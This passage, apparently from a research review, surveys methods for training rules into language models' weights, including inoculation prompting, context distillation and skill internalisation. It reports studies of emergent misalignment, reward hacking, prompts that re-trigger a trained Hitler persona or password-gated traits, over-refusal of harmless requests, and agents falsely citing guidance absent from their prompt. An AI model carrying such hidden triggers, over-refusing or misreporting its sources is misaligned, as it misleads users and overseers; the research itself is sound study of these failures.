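The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement with Wichers and colleagues about *k*. The new study used around 10,000 examples for its pairs of styles, while Wichers and colleagues used fewer than 1,700. In the new study, irrelevant prompts suppressed these traits more as the dataset grew, but dataset size had no clear effect with Spanish and capitals. The two groups also used different models.

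Testing with a different neutral system prompt from the one used in training was often enough to reduce emergent misalignment. A researcher could mistake this reduction for a benefit of the training method. But the authors do not think conditionalization explains everything. They think inoculation prompting, when it works well, acts mainly on the unwanted trait. They cannot say how large each effect is, and they ran each condition only once, on fairly small models.

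In the insecure-code and reward-hacking setups, some irrelevant prompts reduced misalignment more than they reduced the narrow behaviour, which can make an irrelevant sentence appear to target misalignment selectively. A reply under the post suggests this may be because the model is trained directly on the narrow behaviour, while misalignment is a side effect that requires much broader generalisation. A smaller *k* may remove these broader effects first.

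### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

If training ties an unwanted behaviour to a prompt, other prompts may also trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When asked for its name in that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time.

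The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt at test time, seven of the ten trained models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time, much less often than ordinary models did. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models for which inoculation had worked, much higher than in ordinary models given the same prompt.

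The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced the behaviour at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced rates of up to 90% in others. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wordings had this effect, so the range of triggers is hard to predict. The researchers also tested models trained on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers in these models, but not in the original model.

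By the gradient argument, this problem should shrink if a model trains on answers it wrote itself under the same prompt, because those answers contain little it wouldn't already produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with obviously false answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions under the exact training prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's answers. Benign and opposite versions of the prompt no longer had any effect. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

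Reasoning in the training data also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the training prompt was 18.4% with answers written without reasoning and 3.1% with answers that included it. When the researchers had the answers written with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning, the rate was 6.3%, so the text of the reasoning accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Both results may help explain why Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, where models train on their own outputs and reason before answering.

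A behaviour can become conditional on a topic, without any fixed prompt, if the training examples that show the behaviour share that topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

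### Showing the wanted behaviour under other prompts

Standard inoculation puts a request for the unwanted trait in every training prompt, so no example shows the model how to behave without that request. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) introduces stratified inoculation prompting, which needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The method pairs these with varied prompts that don't request the unwanted trait, and keeps the inoculation prompt on all other examples.

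The researchers tested six pairs of traits in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, but they repeated these examples to fill a quarter of the training run. When the prompt didn't request the unwanted trait, it appeared less often than with standard inoculation in all six setups. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait.

The repetition alone can't explain this. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the same clean examples equally often but left the inoculation prompt on all of them, the results improved less. In another comparison, they repeated nothing and changed only the prompts on the clean 5%. Replacing the inoculation prompt with a single neutral prompt reduced the unwanted trait on average, and using varied prompts reduced it further. When the unwanted trait was poetic style, however, the single neutral prompt worked less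 well than standard inoculation.

Mistakenly including examples of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts made the trait much more common at test time, but mistakenly putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm. This would be expected if the model learns from the contrast between the two groups of examples, because the first mistake directly trains the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts.

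The inoculation prompt could still bring out the unwanted trait. To restrict the trait further, the researchers added a clause to the request saying it applied only when a certain password was present, and included clean examples with wrong passwords or none. Even the most effective wrong password then brought out much less of the trait than the right one. A model can therefore learn to depend on a very specific part of a prompt, rather than on anything similar, if the training data contains suitable contrasts.

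### When fine-tuning makes wording matter less

By contrast, Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found that training small models under one instruction made them less dependent on its wording. Choi trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, with the same instruction in every training prompt. Choi then tested them with ten paraphrases of that instruction, none identical to it, and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ranking score (from 0 to 1) across the ten.

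| Model | Before training | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

The smallest model's scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 before training and from 0.48 to 0.55 after training with the short instruction. In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither change was statistically reliable, but the difference between the two instructions was. A Gemma model of similar size showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and a Mistral model showed none.

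The scoring method also affected the results on a product-search task. When Choi scored the 8-billion-parameter model's written answers, sensitivity seemed to rise after training. The rise largely disappeared when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Formatting errors don't explain the difference, because almost all the written answers were in the right format.

Lower sensitivity doesn't show that a model has internalised the task. Every paraphrase still explained what to do, so the small models may have become better at reading instructions. The paraphrases also shared features with the training instruction, including the answer labels "Relevant" and "Irrelevant", so a model that depended on those words would look robust in this test. Removing the instruction, or replacing it with an unrelated one that kept the labels, would distinguish these possibilities.

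### Telling meaning from presence

A prompt can affect a model through its meaning or merely because the same words appeared in training. To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues taught a model meanings for two arbitrary names. They first trained it to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, using one of these sentences as the system prompt.

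When tested with a neutral prompt, the model trained as Bob used capitals but not Spanish, much as if its training prompt had asked for Spanish directly. Training as Alice had the opposite effect, though a weaker one than asking for capitals directly. Both training prompts were fixed and neither directly requested Spanish or capitals, so the mere presence of a fixed prompt can't explain the opposite effects. The difference must come from what the model had learned to associate with each name.

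Their experiment on subliminal learning suggests the opposite. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training and 25% after training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher. A training prompt about hating owls prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" apparently mattered more than the attitude towards owls. Dubiński and colleagues' opposite instructions provide similar evidence at test time, because they kept some of the training prompt's words but reversed its meaning.

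Another way to isolate a marker's effect is to attach it to different content. Berczi, Kim and colleagues did this without fine-tuning in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They filled a prompt with biographical facts about Hitler inside tags and ordinary assistant answers without tags. The model took on Hitler's persona mainly when the question also had tags. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the pattern. The tags mean nothing by themselves, so the model must have learned their role from the text they accompanied.

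For a stated rule, meaning and presence are harder to separate, because deleting the text removes both. Blanking out the bay numbers at test time helps, but a developer can also vary the training prompts. Suppose the depot trains three models and tests each of them on the parcel description alone:

| Text before each parcel in training | Expected result if the list's content prevents storage | Expected result if the model depends on fixed wording |
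|---|---|---|
| The same sentence about opening hours | Right | Guesses |
| The list, always in the same words | Guesses | Guesses |
| The list, in constantly changing words | Guesses | Right |

The middle row describes the usual way to train with a stated rule, which can't distinguish the two explanations. The last row shows why rephrasing may do less for a stated rule than it did for the French answers. A request for playfulness contains no French, so the model still had to learn the French from the training answers. But every paraphrase of the list contains the bay numbers, so training still puts little pressure on the model to store them.

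The cipher experiment favours the explanation in the first column. Its prompts gave different rules for different strings, and the fixed headings remained at test time. The model whose prompts had always included the rules still did no better than chance without them, which missing fixed wording cannot easily explain.

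## Training methods that move a rule into the weights

The parcel depot can train its bay numbers into a model's weights just by leaving the list out of the training prompts, because every training example already gives the right bay. A developer with a long refund policy rarely has thousands of correct answers to train on, and may have to use the policy to generate them.

In most of these methods, a teacher uses the rule to produce training targets, and the student model learns to match them from prompts that omit the rule. The teacher can be another model, an earlier copy of the student, or a program. The student's errors stay large until its weights can replace the rule's text. Self-QA works this way, while rule dropout hides only part of the rule at a time.

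### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to produce, without a prompt, the outputs that it or another model gives with that prompt. Askell and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to replace a long prompt that made a model behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) applied it to instructions, examples and explanations in *Learning by Distilling Context*.

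The teacher receives the rule *r* and an input *x*, and writes an answer *y*. At each token of that answer, software records the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The student receives only *x* and the answer so far, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two at each token:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid r, x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid r, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

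The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A version that takes less compute fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers as ordinary text, without using the probabilities.

In the depot example, a teacher with the list in its prompt gives the correct bay a probability of 0.98, and a student without the list gives it 0.25. The gradient at the correct bay's logit is 0.98 − 0.25 = 0.73 in size, almost as large as the 0.75 from an ordinary training item without the list. Context distillation thus restores the error signal that a rule in the student's prompt would remove. However, the student also learns any mistakes the teacher makes in applying the list.

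### Training on the student's own answers

In ordinary context distillation, the student practises only on text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the student write the answer, without the rule. The teacher then processes the same answer with the rule in its prompt, and training compares their probabilities at each token. The new method also reverses the direction of the divergence:

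$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid r, x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

The direction matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the depot's rule allows brown parcels in bay 4 or bay 7 but not in bay 1, and the teacher gives these bays probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The table compares two imperfect students:

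| Student's probabilities for bays 4, 7 and 1 | Divergence from teacher to student (older method) | Divergence from student to teacher (on-policy method) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| One third each | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The older loss heavily penalises missing anything the teacher might do, so it favours the student that sends a third of the brown parcels to a forbidden bay over the one that uses only one permitted bay. The reversed loss has the opposite preference.

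Ye and colleagues tested both methods with system prompts for medical questions and for judging whether a statement is harmful. Each student had the same size as its teacher. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model and task | Untrained, no prompt | Untrained, with prompt | Older distillation, no prompt | On-policy distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
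| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Every student did better without the prompt than the untrained model did with it. The content of the prompt can't explain all of that gain, because the students also practised on thousands of questions, and the researchers inflated the results by choosing each model's saved version by its score on the test itself. Distilling from a teacher that never had the prompt would show how much of the gain comes from practice alone. The 30.7% is well below chance for a yes-or-no judgement, so the prompt probably helped that model mainly with the answer format.

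A fixed teacher worked much better than one that changed along with the student. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the scores were 53.9% with the fixed teacher and 18.8% with the changing one. Distillation also helped small models use a larger model's notes on solving mathematics problems. Putting the same notes in their prompts made the small models less accurate.

### Turning a model that reads into a teacher

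Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*, ran most of a full removal test on a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. One of their rules required negative answers about the environmental policies of an invented President Bob and positive answers about everything else Bob did in politics. Another required the model to refuse harmful requests disguised as role-play while still answering harmless ones. The table shows the average score over the two halves of each rule, after training on 64 examples:

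| Training | Rule in the test prompt | President Bob | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 48.0% | 49.5% |
| None | Yes | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| With the rule | Yes | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| With the rule | No | 49.4% | 64.2% |
| Without the rule | No | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| Rule distillation | No | 78.2% | 82.4% |

For the President Bob rule, the internalised share for the model trained with the rule in its prompt is (49.4 − 48.0) / (90.0 − 48.0), or about 3%. Without the rule in its prompt, this model answered negatively about environmental policies only 0.6% of the time. The share for the safety rule is about 40%, probably because the model already had some tendency to refuse harmful requests and training only had to strengthen it. Yang and colleagues describe dependence on the rule's text as a shortcut. Training on the examples without the rule worked much better, so the examples themselves were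 sufficient.

Their method, rule distillation, uses the dependent model as the teacher. Training with the rule in the prompt had made it a better reader, which is what a teacher needs to be. A student without the rule then learns to match the teacher's output probabilities and also its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next:

$$L = L_{\text{outputs}} + \alpha L_{\text{hidden}}$$

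The second term measures the average distance between the two models' hidden states over all layers and answer tokens, and *α* sets its weight. In a task with an invented operation that adds two numbers and then adds 1, including this term raised accuracy from 28.2% to 97.4% with 32 training examples, and from 3.2% to 55.8% with 8. The hidden states probably help because they contain far more information about how the teacher used the rule than a short numerical answer does.

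Rule distillation beat training on the examples alone by 7.9 points on the President Bob rule and 6.4 on safety. The gains are useful, but most of the improvement over training with the rule in the prompt came from leaving it out. Matching hidden states also requires access to both models' internal activity, which customers of commercial fine-tuning services don't have.

### Company policies for agents

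Companies give AI agents policies that are much longer than these rules. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* reports that some take up about 50,000 tokens. The researchers generated artificial policies of controlled difficulty, along with tasks and correct step-by-step solutions. They replaced the policy in the training prompts with a short identifier that indicated which policy applied but not what it contained. This deliberately gates the stored rule on the identifier, which is useful when one model has to store several policies.

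Fine-tuning on solved tasks alone required a great deal of data. The researchers therefore added an earlier stage, with training texts that another model had written about the policy. These included paraphrases, questions and answers, demonstrations of good behaviour, and simulated cases that required the model to apply complicated conditions. The loss in that stage counted all tokens, so the model also learned to predict statements of the rules. The table shows success rates for the hardest policies, in which each decision depended on three nested conditions:

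| Model and training | Untrained, policy in prompt | 1,000 solved tasks | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, solved tasks only | 53% | 1% | 13% | 17% | 31% | 36% |
| Qwen3 32B, policy texts first | 53% | 16% | 27% | 39% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, solved tasks only | 1% | 0% | 14% | 26% | 32% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, policy texts first | 1% | 36% | 63% | 72% | 85% | 85% |

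Training the policy into the weights greatly improved the results for Qwen2.5, which could hardly apply the policy from the prompt. Qwen3 was much better at applying it from the prompt, but even after training on 30,000 solved tasks, it scored lower than the untrained model had with the policy in its prompt. It also scored far below the trained Qwen2.5, so a model that applies a policy well from the prompt is not necessarily a good candidate for this training.

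The policy texts helped most when solved tasks were scarce. Part of the benefit came from computing the loss on all tokens. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts, Qwen3 reached 8% with 1,000 solved tasks and 42% with 30,000, compared with 16% and 47% when the loss covered all tokens. Each result comes from a single training run.

On τ-bench, an existing test of customer-service agents, only 282 solved tasks were available for training. Qwen3 scored 26.96% with the policy in its prompt, 23.48% after training on solved tasks alone, and 28.70% after training on both solved tasks and the policy texts. These percentages are consistent with 31, 27 and 33 successes out of 115, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. The full method shortened the input by 34.8% on τ-bench and by up to 97.3% on the artificial policies.

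### Withdrawing instructions during reinforcement learning

An agent skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for one type of task, such as heating food in a simulated kitchen. Skills help an agent succeed early in reinforcement learning, but the agent may come to depend on them.

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, dealt with this by reducing the maximum number of skill files in three stages. For household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, the limits were six, three and zero. Every ten training steps, they tested the agent with and without each file and kept only the files that helped most. The benefit of the files rose at first, as the agent learned to use them, then fell towards zero.

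A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 86.3% of the household tasks with the skill files in its test prompts and 87.9% without them. When all six files stayed available throughout training, removing them at test time lowered the success rate by 12 to 13 percentage points. When files were withdrawn during training but the remaining ones were chosen at random, the success rate still fell from 76.6% with the files to 62.9% without them.

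The pattern was similar for WebShop, a simulated online shop with 128 test tasks:

| Model | With skill text | Without skill text |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL0, 3 billion parameters | 64.1% | 66.4% |
| SKILL0, 7 billion parameters | 71.9% | 74.2% |

Each difference amounts to three tasks, so removing the text made practically no difference.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found in *SKILLC* that agents trained with SKILL0 did much better with the skills than without them throughout training. They attribute this to how reinforcement learning assigns credit. The usual algorithm compares each attempt with the average of a group. Suppose a group has four attempts with the skill, all successful, and four without it, one successful. The average success rate is 5/8, so the success without the skill counts as 0.375 better than average. If it were compared only with attempts made without the skill, it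 would count as 0.75 better.

SKILLC adds this separate comparison. It also gives attempts made without the skill a bonus that grows with the gap between the two groups, and gives attempts made with the skill an equal penalty. Both disappear once the gap closes. With a 7-billion-parameter model tested without skills, SKILLC succeeded 90.6% of the time in ALFWorld and 74.0% in WebShop, compared with 85.9% and 70.9% for SKILL0. The gap between performance with and without the skills closed during training. Practising under both conditions took about 30% more computation than training without skills.

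It is less clear whether the agents needed the skills. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning method that never used skill text reached 90.8% in ALFWorld and 72.8% in WebShop, about the same as SKILLC. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* reports 92.0% in ALFWorld for ordinary reinforcement learning without skills and 81.0% for SKILL0, which also took more than three times as long to train. Lu and colleagues, however, had found that SKILL0 scored 8 points higher than the ordinary method. An agent that succeeds without the skill text no longer depends on it, but may have learned the task by trial and error instead of from the text.

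### Deleting skills from recorded work

Reinforcement learning requires a simulator for the agent to practise in. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) instead used recordings of real users' sessions. They selected successful sessions in which an agent had loaded a widely applicable skill, such as a procedure for debugging. They deleted the skill's text and every reference to loading it, kept the agent's later actions, and fine-tuned a model on the result. They also trained a control model on the same sessions with the skills left in.

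In the test, each model continued a recorded session from just before the agent had loaded a skill. An AI judge compared its continuation with that of the untrained model:

| Model and training sessions | Preferred to the untrained model | Still tried to load a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, skills left in | 58.9% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, skills deleted | 82.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, skills left in | 35.1% | 59.5% |
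| Qwen2.5 72B, skills deleted | 62.4% | 0.9% |

Because the sessions were matched, this is good evidence that the text in the prompt limited what the models learned to do without it, but weaker evidence that they stored particular skills. The 8-billion-parameter model did just as well on tasks whose skills were absent from its training data, winning 82.2% of those comparisons, so it may have learned a general habit of doing the work instead of looking for instructions. The test replayed recorded tool results and stopped after three rounds, so it didn't measure whether the agents would have finished the job.

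Some skills contain information that a model should look up, such as the details of a private system. Training only on sessions with deleted skills reduced how often the models loaded these skills, from 50.0% to 13.2% for the smaller model and from 65.4% to 7.0% for the larger one. Adding one intact session for every four edited ones restored the rates to 52.6% and 65.8% but reduced the gains elsewhere. The improvement in average quality score over the untrained model fell from 54.4% to 42.8% for the smaller model and from 16.0% to 7.3% for the larger one.

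### Answers that refer to guidance the model can't see

Removing the rule from the prompt leaves any mention of it in the teacher's answer. For example, a teacher at the depot might write "According to the list, green parcels go to bay 7". A student trained on this answer without the list learns the bay, but also learns to cite a list that isn't in its prompt. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* calls this context misalignment, and reports how often such references carry over from the training answers to trained models.

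Two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, attempted household tasks, online shopping and visual puzzles with a skill in their prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on their own successful attempts. When the skill was deleted from the training prompts, the models cited missing guidance in 12.2% to 46.0% of test attempts, compared with at most 2.2% when it was kept.

The false references did not stop the models from succeeding, and deleting the skill from training gave better results in all six comparisons. The table shows success without the skill at test time:

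| Task and model | Untrained | Trained with skill kept | Trained with skill deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, 4B | 39.4% | 76.3% | 83.9% |
| Household tasks, 9B | 48.2% | 74.8% | 82.8% |
| Shopping, 4B | 6.8% | 35.4% | 39.2% |
| Shopping, 9B | 6.6% | 43.0% | 46.8% |
| Puzzles, 4B | 2.0% | 5.25% | 13.25% |
| Puzzles, 9B | 7.0% | 20.0% | 27.5% |

This is the reverse of the *AutoMaster* result, in which keeping written advice in the training prompts helped in all six comparisons. The difference may arise because small models there imitated a much stronger one, while here each model imitated itself and had less to learn beyond what the skill had added. Nobody has tested this explanation. Models trained with the skill kept in the prompt still improved greatly on most tasks. Demonstrations of long tasks contain much that a page of instructions doesn't determine, so a model still makes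 errors it can learn from even when the instructions are in the prompt.

The harm is that users told that an agent is following "the guidance" can't check it, because the prompt contains no such guidance. Further reinforcement learning didn't remove these false references, because the reward depended only on success. After 60 more updates, they still occurred at 69% to 86% of their earlier rate.

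To repair the training data, the researchers built a detector that scores each sentence. It uses the original model, before training, to measure how much more probable each token *y*ₜ is with the skill *s* in the prompt than without it:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A large difference isn't enough to identify a false reference, because the skill also makes sensible plans more probable. The detector therefore also uses the model's hidden states, which help to separate "I should check the container" from the same plan attributed to a skill. The sentences it selects don't count toward the training loss, but they stay in the text so that later steps still follow from them.

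Ignoring those sentences during training reduced false references by 72.5% to 94.6% with no significant loss of success. In the shopping task, the smaller model's rate of false references fell from 46.0% to 3.4%. The method ignored at most 1.21% of the smaller model's training tokens. Ignoring a similar share of random sentences in the shopping task left the rate at 49.4%. Rewriting the sentences also worked but required more resources.

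### Rules for conduct

Developers have used the same principle to train models to follow safety rules. According to *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Llama 2-Chat's developers generated answers with a safety prompt and then fine-tuned the model on those answers without the prompt. OpenAI's deliberative alignment adds written reasoning about the safety specification to the training targets. A later reinforcement learning stage uses a judge model with the specification in its prompt.

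Here the model is supposed to recall the specification and reason about it, so its references to text that isn't in the prompt are intended. The reasoning becomes misleading if the model misremembers the rule or presents remembered text as part of the current prompt.

OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules, while reducing refusals of harmless requests and improving generalisation to situations unlike the training data. Measuring refusals of harmless requests matters too, because a model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak. In Yang and colleagues' safety experiment, for example, rule distillation with 64 examples raised refusals of harmful requests from 2% to 91%, but correct handling of harmless ones fell from 97% to 73.8%.

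Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models explains how they should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models on documents about the constitution. The training target is therefore text about the rules, as with the policy texts for agents. Context distillation instead leaves out the rules and trains only on the behaviour they produce.

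Training on the constitution documents reduced misbehaviour in situations very different from the training data, and so did training on stories about AIs that behave well. In another experiment, models trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost never misbehaved in a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

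That last result fits the definition of a shortcut, because performance improved only on data like the training data. Doing well in an audit that uses a different kind of situation is therefore better evidence that a model has internalised a rule than a high score on held-out examples similar to the training data. But these experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show whether the models had stored the constitution's principles or acquired better habits.

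### When the rule comes back

If a model has internalised a rule, putting the rule back in its prompt should make no difference. *When Context Returns* tested this for on-policy context distillation in 14 combinations of model and task. In 8 of them, restoring the original text to the prompt clearly lowered accuracy and made many previously correct answers wrong. The loss trains the student model only on prompts without the text, so it does not directly control how the model behaves when the text is present.

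As a repair, the researchers added a penalty for differences between the student's own outputs with and without the text. The output without the text serves as a fixed reference, and training moves the output with the text towards it:

| Model and task | Ordinary method, no text | Ordinary method, text restored | With penalty, no text | With penalty, text restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 74.8% | 65.3% | 74.7% | 75.3% |
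| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 51.8% | 40.6% | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Sokoban | 51.0% | 32.8% | 52.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Frozen Lake | 73.4% | 86.5% | 74.5% | 70.1% |

The penalty does harm when the student could still benefit from the text after training, because it teaches the student to ignore that text. This happened in Frozen Lake (last row), a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes.

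The researchers also report how often restoring the text turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This rate is hard to interpret for the games, because the models picked their moves partly at random and would sometimes have lost a second game even without the text. In Frozen Lake, the rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was 41.2%, but the model won only 52.6% of games with the text, so the rate would have been 47.4% if results with and without the text were unrelated. The drop in its win rate, from 63.8% without the text to 52.6% with it, is better evidence that the text hurt performance. The medical questions don't have this problem, because the models always chose the most probable answer. Each result comes from one training run.

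Distillation can also affect unrelated tasks. Ye and colleagues found that the on-policy method preserved a model's medical accuracy after training on a safety prompt, leaving it about 4 points higher than the older method did. In *When Context Returns*, however, a different model lost substantial safety accuracy after on-policy training on medical questions. The penalty reduced that loss.

### When the prompt contains a different rule

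A more serious problem appears when the policy changes. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* gave trained models a new policy in the prompt, which either replaced the one they had learned or overrode part of it. With the hardest policies, the untrained Qwen3 model scored 53%. After training on solved tasks alone, it scored at most 2% with a replacement policy and 0% with a partial override. After training on the policy texts as well, it scored 5% to 8% with a replacement and 9% to 25% with a partial override.

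A general test of instruction following would not have revealed the problem, because the models scored 44% on one before training and between 42% and 47% after. The instructions in that test specify things like length or format, which don't conflict with a stored policy.

The trained models also became worse at answering questions about the policy they had stored. The untrained model scored 76 out of 100 with the policy in its prompt. Without the policy in its prompt, the model scored 59 after training on the policy texts and 1,000 solved tasks, and 13 after 30,000 solved tasks, although it had become much better at carrying out the policy. An agent needs to be able to answer such questions when customers ask why it refused a refund.

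### When to keep the rule in the prompt

Frequently changing rules belong in the prompt, because editing text is quicker than retraining. Frequent changes also limit the savings from moving a rule into the weights. If internalising a 50,000-token policy costs as much as processing 600 million prompt tokens, the developer needs 12,000 calls before the next revision to recover the cost. Many services charge less for prompt openings that repeat across calls, which raises the number of calls needed.

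Keeping the rule in the prompt is also better when different customers have different rules, when the model has to quote the rule accurately, or when the developer has only a few hundred solved cases. A model that already applies the rule well from its prompt may do worse after internalisation, as Qwen3 did. Internalising makes more sense for a stable rule that applies to very many calls, or for a model that can't apply the rule well from its prompt.

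A developer can also divide the material, as Liu and colleagues did when they trained general procedures into the model's weights and left details of particular systems in files. At the depot, a model could learn how to handle damaged labels and missing weights but still read the bay numbers from the list. The developer should test the model with a changed list before relying on it, because training on a list that never changed could teach the model to ignore new numbers.
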